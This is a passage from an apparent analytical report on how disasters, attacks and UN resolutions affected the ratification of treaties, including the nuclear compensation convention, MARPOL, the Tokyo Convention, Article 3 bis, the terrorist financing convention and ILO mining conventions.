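Japan's reactor manufacturers were also looking for customers abroad, and a supplier has the same interest in channelling as a clean-up contractor. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body, explained why this convention suited Japan better than the two older ones. The Paris Convention's members are mostly in the European Union, and those of the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability are mainly in central and eastern Europe and Latin America. The new convention could include South Korea, China and Taiwan, where an accident might send radiation across a border,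 and the south-east Asian countries that were expected to build their first reactors. These countries could also join more easily, because a state needs only a national law that meets the convention's standards.

Exports explain the timing less well, because Japanese companies already wanted to sell reactors before 2011. A supplier also gains protection only when the buying country is a party, so Japan's ratification would do little for its exporters unless Asian customers also joined. In their 2015 statements, officials talked about persuading those customers to join and about the many countries planning nuclear power, but did not mention sales.

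Two of these explanations, the discredited assumption about safety and the need for foreign contractors, depend on the accident. The other two already applied before it and had not led the government to act, so the accident very probably prompted Japan's acceptance. It is less clear whether it did so mainly by changing officials' beliefs or by creating a practical problem that the treaty could help with. A change in beliefs could have occurred in any country that thought its reactors safe, while the practical problem was limited to the country with a wrecked plant to clean up.

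The behaviour of other governments fits the second explanation better. Fukushima gave every nuclear state a reason to reconsider liability, yet the only other state to ratify between the accident and January 2015 was the United Arab Emirates, which was then building its first reactors. The Canada Treaty Series' *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2018) records that Canada signed in December 2013 but was not bound until June 2017. There was no rush to join, and the treaty did not need one to enter into force.

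### Who has joined since 2015

The convention entered into force on 15 April 2015 with six parties. Canada, India, Ghana, Montenegro and Benin had joined by September 2019, bringing the total to eleven. The United Kingdom acceded in October 2025 and became the twelfth party on 1 January 2026. It was the first member of the Paris Convention to join. Ten years earlier, Matthews and Kuyler had written that it was unclear whether any western European country would.

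Britain joined for commercial reasons, not in response to an accident. The UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026) says that joining will give investors and the nuclear supply chain more confidence and so help new projects go ahead. Japan could have had much the same benefits at any time after 1997. They were enough for Britain in 2025, fourteen years after Fukushima, so Japan might eventually have joined for the same reasons even without the accident.

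Eleven signatories have never ratified the convention, among them Australia, the Czech Republic, Italy and Ukraine. It covers about 45% of the world's reactors, counting Britain's, according to an IAEA release reposted by Energy Jobline (2025). Most of the rest are in France, Russia, China and South Korea. China and Germany sent observers to the parties' meeting in June 2025, according to the IAEA, but observers take on no obligations. In July 2026 the European Commission made a proposal on the participation of Lithuania, which has signed, and Poland, which has not. As of August, neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position, according to BILL's legislative tracker entry, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026).

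The convention is in force but still lacks important members. Japan most wanted its neighbours to join, but China and South Korea, which both have large reactor fleets, remain outside. If a reactor on the Chinese coast released radiation over Kyushu, the convention would give Japanese victims no claim on the fund. Fukushima helped the convention reach its entry threshold, which took one large state, but did much less to widen its coverage, which depends on many states joining.

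### The chemical rules that held up MARPOL

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which governments adopted in London in November 1973, had a different problem. To enter into force, it needed ratification by fifteen states whose merchant fleets together made up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Shipping was concentrated under a few flags, above all Liberia's, so a handful of large registers could supply most of the tonnage, but small registers could not reach the threshold without them. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified, with less than 1% of world tonnage between them.

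MARPOL's detailed rules are in annexes. A state that joined had to accept both Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on liquid chemicals carried in bulk, while the other annexes were optional. IEADB, a database of international environmental agreements, quotes the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, as saying that technical problems with Annex II had been "a major obstacle" to ratification for some states. A government that was ready to control oil pollution from its tankers could not do so through MARPOL until it had also solved the problems with Annex II.

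A series of tanker accidents followed in the winter of 1976–77. In one of the best known, the *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Massachusetts in December 1976 and spilled its cargo of fuel oil. In February 1978 the IMO held a Conference on Tanker Safety and Pollution Prevention, which the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *MARPOL Convention* describes as a response to those accidents.

On 17 February the conference adopted a protocol, a supplementary treaty that changes or adds to an existing one. The protocol absorbed the 1973 convention, so a state joining the protocol took on both. It changed the oil rules in Annex I. It also postponed the chemical rules for at least three years after the protocol entered into force, according to *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)* in ECOLEX, an environmental law database. The conference did not lower the threshold for entry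 into force. Article V of the protocol, which i-law reproduces, again requires fifteen states with half the world's tonnage to join, followed by a twelve-month wait.

The combined treaty, MARPOL 73/78, entered into force on 2 October 1983, so the fifteen states must have met the threshold by October 1982, about four and a half years after the conference. The 1973 convention had made almost no progress in its first three years.

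The change to the text was small compared with its effect. The chemical rules stayed in the treaty and every state that joined still accepted them, but states had more time to prepare. Annex II could not bind anyone before October 1986, thirteen years after governments had first agreed on it, so a government could ratify the oil rules while its engineers and port authorities were still working on chemicals. The concession also carried little political risk, because the accidents had spilled oil, and people angry about oil on beaches were unlikely to be upset by a delay to rules on chemical tankers.

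The accidents' influence on the conference is well established, but their influence on the ratifications is harder to show. Shipping states had known about the trouble with Annex II since the mid-1970s, and nobody had fixed it until the accidents led them to negotiate again. But some of them might have solved the technical problems by the early 1980s anyway and ratified the original text, in which case the accidents only sped up entry into force by some years. In March 1978, a month after the conference, the *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in one of the largest tanker spills in history. It came too late to shape the protocol, but it could have persuaded some governments to ratify it.

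The accidents of 1976–77 opened a policy window, which governments used to negotiate rather than to ratify the treaty they already had. LegaCarta's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, an entry in a database of trade treaties, notes that the 1973 convention never entered into force and is no longer intended to. A statistical model that tracked its ratifications before and after the *Argo Merchant* would show no effect and would not capture the negotiations. By the time enough states had ratified to meet the threshold, the window had probably been closed for years, but the obstacle had gone and ratification no longer needed much public attention.

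Like the nuclear convention, the tanker pollution treaty could enter into force without every state. States with half the world's tonnage were enough to bring it into force before Australia and Argentina joined. The Dutch Treaty Database dates Australia's ratification to October 1987 and Argentina's accession to August 1993.

### Changing a text without an accident

States can also remove an obstacle from a treaty without an accident to prompt them, as the parties to the nuclear compensation convention did in January 2026 when they changed its funding formula.

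Under the original formula, a country without reactors still had to contribute to the shared fund based on its UN assessment rate, unless it was on the minimum rate. The Embassy of Ghana in Austria's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* calls this "a real and practical barrier to accession" for many developing countries, and notes that only three African states had joined. The barrier was worst for countries that were considering nuclear power but had not built any reactors, because they would take on a share of other countries' risks years before they had any of their own.

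Four parties, the required third, asked for a conference, which adopted an amendment by consensus on 13 January 2026. States without reactors will no longer contribute to the fund, and this will cost the other parties almost nothing. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), laid before the UK Parliament, calculates that only two of the twelve parties, Benin and Montenegro, have no reactor capacity, and that losing their payments would shrink the fund by 3,756 SDR, or about £4,000.

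The change required so little that the parties could have made it at any time since 2015. The delay suggests that a flaw in a treaty can survive for years because nobody makes fixing it a priority, and the Law of the Sea convention stayed in the US Senate for the same reason. Tanker accidents made MARPOL a priority. The push on the nuclear convention seems to have come from the number of countries now planning their first reactors, and from exporters' interest in having those countries join. The British memorandum mentions both the planned programmes and the confidence that membership would give to companies selling to those countries.

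The amendment has a much stricter threshold than the convention had. It enters into force only when all the parties have ratified it, so that two versions of the formula never apply at once. Any party can delay it by not ratifying, including Benin, the only one absent from the conference. The British government expects ratification to go quickly.

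## Ratification demanded by an international body: hijackings, airliners shot down and terrorist finance

The nuclear and tanker treaties could not enter into force without large states. The three treaties in this section, on aviation and terrorism, required only a set number of ratifications, so an incident could bring them into force if it led a few governments anywhere to ratify. They also differ in two other ways: the first treaty dealt with a repeated threat, as hijackers kept seizing aircraft throughout 1968 and 1969, and after later attacks the UN Security Council asked states to ratify a specific treaty.

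### The Tokyo Convention and the hijackings of 1968 and 1969

Governments signed the Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft in Tokyo on 14 September 1963. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had begun studying the subject in 1950. The convention gives the state where an aircraft is registered the power to prosecute crimes committed on board, but other states may prosecute too. Under article 11, the country where a hijacked plane lands must let the passengers and crew continue their journey and return the plane to its owners. Under article 16, it does not have to extradite the hijacker.

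The convention was to enter into force ninety days after its twelfth ratification. The United Nations' *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (1969) gives the date of each ratification. The table lists these dates alongside the number of successful hijackings worldwide, which Klimek (1971), in *International Law*, took from an earlier study.

| Period | Successful hijackings | Ratifications |
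|---|---|---|
| 1964–66 | 2 | 3 |
| 1967 | 5 | 3 |
| 1968 | 30 | 2 |
| 1969, to 8 September | 46 | 4 |

Denmark, Norway and Sweden all ratified the treaty on 17 January 1967, before hijackings began to increase that year. No other state followed until Italy, 21 months later, in October 1968. The United Kingdom, Mexico, Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), Niger and the United States then ratified in less than eleven months. At the earlier pace of six ratifications in five years, the treaty would have reached twelve ratifications in about 1973 instead of September 1969.

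Signatures also picked up. Nine states signed between November 1968 and July 1969, after none had signed between June 1967 and the end of October 1968, according to the depositary's list, ICAO's *Convention relative aux infractions et à certains autres actes survenant à bord*.

The United States was the twelfth state to ratify, and its timetable shows whether one hijacking or the whole wave mattered. It had signed in 1963, but President Lyndon Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate only on 25 September 1968. In his *Message to the Senate Transmitting Convention on Offenses and Certain Other Acts* (1968), Johnson attributed the delay to the need to make sure that suitable implementing legislation could be drafted. He called the hijacking provisions particularly important "in the context of recent events" and asked senators to consider the treaty before they adjourned, even though it was late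 in the session. They did not do so, but approved it on 13 May 1969 by 93 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 21* (1969). Senate approval took under eight months, whereas Kelley and Pevehouse found an average of two years for treaties sent to the Senate.

President Nixon ratified the convention on 30 June. On 29 August, members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a TWA airliner and forced it to land in Damascus, where Syria detained six Israeli passengers, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* recounts. The United States deposited its ratification on 5 September, and the convention entered into force on 4 December.

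The TWA hijacking could at most have hurried the delivery of a document that was already finished, since the Senate had voted three and a half months before it and the president had acted two months before it. The *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, written in early September, gives no sign that it did even that. In it, Secretary of State William Rogers listed the steps his department had taken, including approaches to the Soviet Union, ICAO and NATO and a study of an airline boycott of Damascus, but did not mention the treaty. By the middle of the month he was reporting American efforts to persuade other countries to join it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Israeli Attack on Beirut Airport and Hijacking of TWA Flight 840*.

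The American deposit made little difference to when the convention entered into force. If the United States had waited, Israel, which ratified on 19 September 1969, would have been the twelfth state, and the convention would have entered into force two weeks later. Israel may have ratified in response to the detention of its citizens in Damascus, but Spain and Canada ratified by early November, so the convention was close to the twelve ratifications it needed even without Israel. The wave of hijackings very probably brought it into force some years early, though no single hijacking was necessary.

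The states with the most hijacked aircraft were not always the quickest to ratify. Of the six states that completed the required number of ratifications, only the United States, with 51 planes, and Mexico, with five, appear in Klimek's list of countries whose aircraft were hijacked between 1948 and September 1969. The list also includes one plane from the Bahamas, then a British colony. Colombia had thirteen planes hijacked, more than any country except the United States, but ratified only in 1973. Venezuela had five and ratified in 1983. Hijackings of a country's own aircraft explain the American and Mexican decisions better than they explain the general pattern. A government could also see hijacking as a threat to its citizens on foreign airlines.

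Most hijacked American planes went to Cuba, which was not a party to the treaty. Klimek counts 83 successful or attempted hijackings to Cuba between May 1961 and August 1969. The United States most wanted cooperation from Cuba and Syria, but the treaty placed no duty on either government when it entered into force, because Syria did not accede until 1980 and Cuba until 2001.

The convention also provides an early test of whether a formal request speeds up ratification. On 25 November 1970, the UN General Assembly (1970) approved a resolution on hijacking that invited states to ratify or accede to the Tokyo Convention. The vote was 105 to none, with eight abstentions. Seventeen states had joined in the twelve months before the vote, and fifteen joined in the twelve months after. The request did not speed up ratification, although it may have prevented a slowdown. Governments also had another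 treaty to ratify, a stronger one on hijacking signed at The Hague in December 1970.

### Article 3 bis and the aircraft Cuba shot down

A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines jet on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. On 10 May 1984, governments meeting in Montreal adopted a protocol adding Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people on board when intercepting one.

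As with Chernobyl, a disaster led to a new text, but this one took more than fourteen years to enter into force, largely because it needed 102 ratifications. According to the dates in ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, twelve states had ratified by July 1985 and fifty by the end of 1988. With the Tokyo Convention's threshold of twelve, the article could have been in force within about a year and a half of the conference. Governments still cared about airliners after 1984, but they had agreed on a rule that needed ratification by two-thirds of ICAO's members, and after the first few years ratifications slowed to about four a year.

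On 24 February 1996, Cuban MiG-29 fighters shot down two small civil aircraft flown by an exile group from Florida, killing four people. The protocol then had 80 ratifications. Three days after the attack, the UN Security Council deplored it in *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1996). On 26 July the Council adopted resolution 1067, which the United States had sponsored. China and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' press release *By 13-0-2 Vote* (1996). *Security Council resolution 1067 (1996) on the conclusion of the ICAO report* (1996) urged all states that had not ratified the protocol to do so "as soon as possible", and to comply with the article in the meantime.

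The table shows the number of ratifications in ICAO's list in the two years before and after each event. It also includes an earlier and much deadlier case, the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing 290 people.

| Event | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner shot down, 3 July 1988 | 23 | 8 |
| Cuban attack, 24 February 1996 | 10 | 10 |
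| Resolution 1067, 26 July 1996 | 7 | 17 |

Neither attack was followed by faster ratification, even though the one in 1988 killed 290 people. Ratifications became less frequent after 1988, but they usually do once the keenest states have joined, so the fall doesn't mean that the attack discouraged governments from ratifying.

The resolution looks more influential, since ratifications more than doubled in the two years after it. But the increase came late, with six states ratifying in the first year and eleven in the second, nine of them between March and July 1998. The delay could be due to slow parliaments, a campaign by ICAO, or governments seeing that the protocol, which had 90 ratifications by the end of 1997, was approaching the threshold. The depositary's list doesn't record motives, and the right explanation cannot be determined from the dates alone.

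Even if the resolution caused all of the speed-up, it brought the protocol into force less than two years sooner, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. At the earlier rate of five ratifications a year, the remaining 22 would have taken until about the middle of 2000. The protocol entered into force on 1 October 1998, when Guinea became the 102nd state to ratify.

Individual states responded differently. Cuba, which the Council had condemned by name, deposited its ratification on 28 September 1998, three days before the protocol entered into force. Without Cuba, the protocol would not have had enough ratifications until Burkina Faso's in December. China, which had abstained on the resolution, ratified a year after the vote. The United States sponsored a resolution urging every state to ratify the protocol but, according to ICAO's list, has not ratified it.

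The resolution's wording may help explain why governments felt little urgency to ratify. The Council described the ban on shooting at civil aircraft as part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. This helped the Council condemn Cuba, which had not yet ratified, but it also meant that ratifying would add little, since by the Council's account every state already had the main duty.

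### The Terrorist Financing Convention after 11 September 2001

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism on 9 December 1999. States that join must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and must be able to freeze and seize such funds. The convention would enter into force thirty days after the 22nd ratification.

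By the morning of 11 September 2001, four states had joined the convention: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. Antigua and Barbuda became the twenty-second on 11 March 2002, six months after the attacks, and the convention entered into force on 10 April. The totals below come from the deposit dates in Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*.

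| Date | States that had joined | Joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 September 2001 | 4 | 2 |
| End of 2001 | 16 | 12 |
| End of 2002 | 64 | 48 |
| End of 2003 | 107 | 43 |
| End of 2004 | 132 | 25 |
| End of 2005 | 149 | 17 |

Nearly every state has now joined the terrorist financing convention, which has 191 parties according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*.

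This is a far larger change than anything that followed the attacks on civil aircraft, but the convention was not quite dormant. It had been open for signature for only twenty months, and many of the 43 states that had signed it were probably still preparing laws. The UN's 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, which also needed 22 ratifications, entered into force in May 2001, about three years and five months after its adoption. On the same timetable, the financing convention would have entered into force in the spring of 2003, so the September 11 attacks and what followed probably brought it into force about a year earlier. They had a greater effect on how many states joined, since more than a hundred did so after the threshold had been reached.

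### What resolution 1373 added

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the 11 September attacks. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to make decisions that bind all UN members. Some of the resolution's provisions are binding duties and others are requests, and the verb used in each shows which it is.

Under the paragraphs beginning with "decides", all states had to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and stop anyone on their territory from making funds available to them. They also had to deny terrorists safe haven and bring them to justice. These duties applied at once, including to states that had never signed a terrorism treaty. Under a paragraph beginning with "calls upon", the Council asked states to join the relevant treaties as soon as possible,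 and named the 1999 convention. Ratification itself remained voluntary. The Council also set up a committee to monitor the resolution and asked every state to report to it within 90 days. (The distinction would matter for AI too, a subject the Council discussed at a session in 2026.)

The binding duties made voluntary ratification easier. A government often has to change its laws before it can ratify a treaty, and Johnson gave this reason for holding back the Tokyo Convention for five years. Resolution 1373 required governments to pass laws against terrorist financing whether or not they ratified the convention. After that, ratifying took little more than a vote and depositing the instrument of ratification. EU rules may have made the industrial accidents convention easier to ratify in the same way.

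The 2001 reporting requirement also set a date by which each government had to write to a committee of the Security Council about its progress, and ratification was an easy achievement to report. Resolution 1067 had no such requirement, so a government that ignored its 1996 request did not have to explain itself to anyone.

The effect of the resolution is hard to separate from that of the attacks because they were so close together. Seven states (Luxembourg, Austria, Indonesia, Jordan, Denmark, Belgium and Turkey) signed the convention after the attacks but before the resolution, so some governments clearly did not need the Council's encouragement to sign. About 80 more signed between the resolution and the end of the year, when the period for signature closed, but the deadline would have produced some of those signatures anyway.

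Two other pressures encouraged states to ratify that autumn. World leaders came to New York for the General Assembly's main debate, which the attacks had delayed until 10–16 November. Eight of the twelve ratifications between the attacks and the end of the year came during those seven days. In October, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told countries to ratify the convention. A poor FATF assessment can make foreign banks wary of a country, so small financial centres such as Monaco, Cyprus and Antigua had a commercial reason to ratify early. All three were among the first 22 states to do so. This fits the finding by Milton and colleagues that states join counterterrorism treaties largely to send a signal.

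The United States, which suffered the attacks, was not among those 22. It ratified on 26 June 2002, as the 37th state, when the convention was already in force. Some of the states that mattered most to investigators took much longer. Saudi Arabia, the home of fifteen of the nineteen hijackers, ratified in August 2007, Pakistan acceded in June 2009, and Iran acceded only in October 2025. These governments did not act quickly on the Council's request, although their duties under resolution 1373 had applied since 2001.

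The three treaties suggest that the effect of a request to ratify depends on what comes with it. The General Assembly's 1970 invitation had no visible effect, and resolution 1067 was followed by a modest, delayed rise in ratifications. Resolution 1373 combined a request with binding duties and a reporting deadline, and states ratified much faster. But it also followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people in the most powerful country in the world. A smaller attack might not have persuaded the Security Council to impose such duties, so the size of the incident and the strength of the demand are not really separate causes.

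### Do crises make bad law?

Hilary Charlesworth, an Australian international lawyer, argued in *International Law: A Discipline of Crisis* (2002) that her profession pays too much attention to crises. Using the 1999 war over Kosovo as an example, she wrote that lawyers focus on a dramatic event, often before its facts are clear, and neglect the lasting injustices and everyday problems around it. She was writing mainly about how lawyers think, but applied to treaties, her argument raises two worries: that governments will write rules hastily and badly, and that they will ratify to be seen doing something and then do very little.

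Resolution 1373 can fairly be criticized as hasty. Less than three weeks after the attacks, fifteen states agreed on duties for all the others, and the resolution did not define terrorism. A government could therefore freeze the assets of its political opponents and tell the Council that it was complying. Negotiators had agreed on a definition for the 1999 convention nearly two years before the attacks. It covers acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government.

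The best argument for using a dormant treaty in a crisis is that its text was negotiated calmly, and governments rush only their consent to it. The Tokyo Convention had thirteen years of preparation behind it, and the United States spent the delay before its ratification checking that workable laws could be written. But a text negotiated before a crisis may not fit it. The Tokyo Convention's drafters were mainly concerned with who could prosecute a crime on board a plane, and by 1969 governments wanted hijackers sent back for trial.

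By March 1970, the treaty had achieved little. At a hearing that month, recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Convention on Offenses and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (1970), Nathaniel Goodrich, general counsel of the Federal Aviation Administration, told senators that he knew of no specific action taken under the convention. Congress had not yet passed the American implementing bill, ten months after the Senate approved the treaty. Senators asked about Raffaele Minichiello, who had hijacked a TWA plane from California to Rome the previous autumn. Italy had ratified the convention before the United States, but it had not returned him, and the convention did not require it to. Goodrich pointed to a new agreement that ICAO's lawyers were drafting in Montreal, which would require states to extradite hijackers or consider prosecuting them.

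Goodrich was speaking only three months after the convention entered into force, so we can learn little from his evidence about its long-term value. It does show that a ratification can take effect internationally before the laws behind it are ready. It also gives some support to the argument that a weak treaty can be a first step, which is one reply to the charge of empty ratification. The gaps that hijackings exposed in the Tokyo Convention became the agenda for its successor.

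Some ratifications of the financing convention were limited, so the totals overstate how far states committed themselves. The convention defines part of its offence by reference to nine older terrorism treaties, and a state may exclude any of the nine that it has not joined. Verdragenbank records that Bahrain excluded six in 2004 and the Bahamas five in 2005. Bangladesh declared in 2005 that its accession should not be treated as inconsistent with its constitutional obligations. Britain, Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands and Canada objected, and several complained that the declaration left unclear how far Bangladesh had agreed to be bound.

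These cases are poor evidence that haste was to blame, because all three states ratified three or four years after the attacks. They had time to prepare and still limited what they accepted. The exclusions were also lawful, and each one ends if the state later joins the excluded treaty and that treaty enters into force for it.

The number of ratifications can understate compliance as well as overstate it. The United States has never ratified Article 3 bis, but it proposed the resolution that condemned Cuba for breaking the same rule.

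## States that join after a disaster or disgrace of their own

Most of the treaties below were already in force, so an incident only had to lead one government to join. The incidents also affected the state more directly than the hijacking of a foreign airliner, because its own people had died, its conduct had embarrassed it, or other governments were threatening to punish it.

### Deaths at home

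On 13 May 2014, 301 workers died in a coal mine at Soma in western Turkey. Turkey had not joined the ILO's Safety and Health in Mines Convention, No. 176, adopted in 1995 and in force since 1998. States that join must have mine inspections and accident reporting, and must give miners the right to leave a dangerous place. Days after the disaster, *Turkey refuses to sign ILO convention regarding safety and health in mines* (Erdil, 2014) reported that unions had tried and failed to get the convention ratified. An official at the union confederation Türk-İş said employers always saw safety as a cost.

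After Soma, the government acted quickly. The dates below come mainly from the minutes of a Turkish parliamentary committee (TBMM, 2014), the official gazette (Resmî Gazete, *176 Sayılı Maden İşyerlerinde Güvenlik ve Sağlık Sözleşmesi*, 2015), and the UN treaty register (United Nations, *Convention (No. 176) concerning safety and health in mines*).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | The labour ministry starts work on the convention, by its own account |
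| 13 May 2014 | Soma disaster |
| 23 September 2014 | The government sends a ratification bill to parliament |
| 22 October 2014 | The foreign affairs committee debates the bill |
| 28 October 2014 | A mine near Ermenek floods, killing 18 |
| 4 December 2014 | Parliament approves ratification |
| 19 January 2015 | The cabinet decides to ratify |
| 23 March 2015 | The ILO registers the ratification |

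The Ermenek flood may have hurried the vote, but it cannot have started the ratification process, because the bill had already been in parliament for five weeks. IndustriALL, a global union federation that had campaigned for the convention for years, wrote to all 535 members of parliament in the two days after the flood, according to its *Global campaign victory*. Parliament voted on the day rescuers recovered the last five bodies, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey approves ILO convention on mining* (2014).

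Soma's influence is harder to judge. Kasım Özer, who headed the labour ministry's safety directorate, told the committee that his staff had begun work on the convention at the start of 2014, months before the disaster. Turkey had been rewriting its labour laws to match the European Union's since 2003 and had passed a separate workplace safety law in 2012. He said that by 2014 the ministry could find no gaps between Turkish law and the convention. Some evidence supports him. Turkey had ratified another ILO safety convention that January, and the government sent parliament a bill to join the ILO's convention on safety in construction on the same day as the mining bill. The mine disaster alone would not explain the construction bill, although a lift accident that had just killed ten workers at a building site might.

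But Özer had a reason to date the ministry's work as early as possible, because he was answering an opposition member, Oktay Ekşi, who had asked how the state could neglect the construction convention for 26 years. Ali Rıza Alaboyun, who chaired parliament's inquiry into Soma, told the committee that the inquiry had pressed the minister to accept No. 176 since it began, and he thanked the minister for taking it up. Both accounts may be true, since officials can prepare a treaty for years without a minister deciding to send it to parliament.

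The disaster's clearest effect was on the speed of ratification. An opposition member asked the committee to give the treaty priority in the full chamber, and a member from the governing party agreed that all parties should pass it without a long debate, which they did six weeks later. Soma probably brought the ratification forward, perhaps by several years if the ministry's preparations were less advanced than Özer said. But a large disaster had not been enough on its own to make Turkey an early member. Alaboyun reminded the committee that a methane explosion had killed 262 miners in 1992, three years before the ILO adopted the convention, and Turkey had then stayed out for almost two decades.

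The gap between disaster and ratification was much longer in Bangladesh. Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Bangladesh joined three ILO conventions in 2025: No. 155 on workplace safety, No. 187 on national systems for improving it, and No. 190 on violence and harassment at work. The government's labour adviser signed the papers in Dhaka on 22 October, which news reports gave as the ratification date. He deposited them in Geneva on 20 November, the ratification date listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention Concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment*. The conventions entered into force for Bangladesh a year later.

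Muhammad Yunus, who led the interim government, linked the ratifications to Rana Plaza. He said the government of 2013 had agreed to do everything and then done nothing, according to *Today is a landmark day for workers' rights* (2025) by BSS, the state news agency. In Prothom Alo's *Government to ratify 3 ILO conventions for workers' rights*, the head of the country's Labour Reform Commission was asked why Bangladesh should accept Convention No. 190 when the United States and India had not. He replied that those countries had never had a Rana Plaza. The president of a knitwear manufacturers' association objected that the government was taking on the conventions voluntarily, at an unstable time.

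The 2013 collapse cannot by itself explain why the government acted in 2025. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was obvious after the collapse and two of the three treaties were ready to sign, but the political conditions were missing until August 2024, when protests drove out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, and Yunus took over. Prothom Alo reported in October 2025 that preparing the ratifications had taken more than a year, so the work must have begun at about the time he took office. The union federation IndustriALL and its Bangladeshi members had meanwhile lobbied for all three conventions in a campaign that continued for more than a decade after the collapse.

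The interim government also had a trade motive. Bangladesh was preparing to leave the UN's list of least developed countries, which would eventually end its duty-free access to the European Union. In BSS's *Simultaneous ratification of 3 ILO conventions is a historic move* (2025), the labour adviser called the timing strategic for that reason. In The Daily Star's *ILO ratifications pave way for GSP+, FTA talks*, the EU's ambassador also linked the ratifications to trade, pointing to GSP+, which gives poorer countries better access to the EU market if they implement certain international conventions.

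However, the EU's rules did not strictly require these three. Bangladesh had already ratified every convention on the EU's list by 2022, according to GSP Hub, a website about the scheme. The ratifications could still have helped Bangladesh's reputation. The EU had been pressing the country over its rights record since 2017, and it also faced a formal complaint at the ILO that it was breaking conventions it had already joined. Rana Plaza led to much of this scrutiny and probably made ratification more likely in the long run. But the change of government and the trade deadline explain the timing much better.

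Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention within six months of a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, but it was probably going to ratify anyway. Members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent on 20 March 1995, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands. Japan had signed the convention in January 1993, committing to a ban on developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Japanese parliament, the Diet, approved it on 28 April 1995, less than six weeks after the attack, and Japan ratified it on 15 September, according to the economy ministry's treaty record, *化学兵器禁止条約*.

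The Diet had passed the law for carrying out the treaty even sooner, on 5 April, sixteen days after the attack, according to METI's *Chemical Weapons*. The law covers declarations by chemical companies and inspections of their plants, and officials could hardly have designed it in sixteen days. They may already have been thinking about sarin, since the subway attack was Japan's second sarin incident in less than a year, according to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' peace organisation. But the simplest explanation is that the government had been preparing to ratify since it signed. The attack may have sped up ratification by a few months, but that is too small an effect to detect.

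The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway had a clearer effect on Japan's domestic law than on its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some of the new controls on sarin and similar chemicals took effect on 5 May 1995, almost two years before the convention entered into force. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry says this was to prevent another such attack. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the attack with raising awareness of the threat from chemical weapons, which is a weaker claim than that it led to ratification. Japan's ratification was the 38th of the 65 needed, so the convention stayed dormant.

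The attack also became an argument for ratification in other countries. *Tokyo terror and chemical arms control* (1995), an article in Arms Control Today, pointed out that if the convention had been in force, all 159 signatories would have needed laws allowing the authorities to act early against such groups. On the second anniversary of the attack, the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC will help in fight against terrorism* cited it to argue for American ratification, which the Senate approved the following month. By then the treaty had the 65 ratifications it needed and was about to enter into force with or without the United States, so senators also faced a deadline unrelated to the attack.

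### Embarrassment

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The United States proposed and signed it, but the Senate did not approve it. Some of the opposition came from veterans who had experienced gas attacks. chemworldwars' *U.S. Ratification Failure* quotes a committee of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, calling gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". The protocol entered into force without the United States in 1928. Sources differ on how it left the Senate in the late 1940s. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* reports that President Truman withdrew it in 1947, while NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that the Senate returned it to him in 1949.

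The Vietnam War revived the issue. In 1966 Hungary told the United Nations that the United States was violating the protocol by using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The American government replied that the protocol did not apply to non-toxic gases or herbicides. Then, in March 1968, nerve agent from an army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed thousands of sheep nearby. A 1969 newspaper editorial, quoted in the chronology CBW Events, asked why the army's precautions had failed in Utah, said that using chemicals in Vietnam violated "the spirit if not the letter" of the protocol, and urged the United States to act without waiting for other countries.

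On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons and promised to ask the Senate to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol (Buergenthal 2017, *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*). He submitted it to the Senate the following August (Nixon 1970, *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Geneva Protocol of 1925*).

The protocol then stalled for another four years because of the same dispute that had put it on the president's agenda, over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. American forces were using both, and the administration wanted to ratify on the understanding that the protocol did not cover them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed with that reading and held the treaty back.

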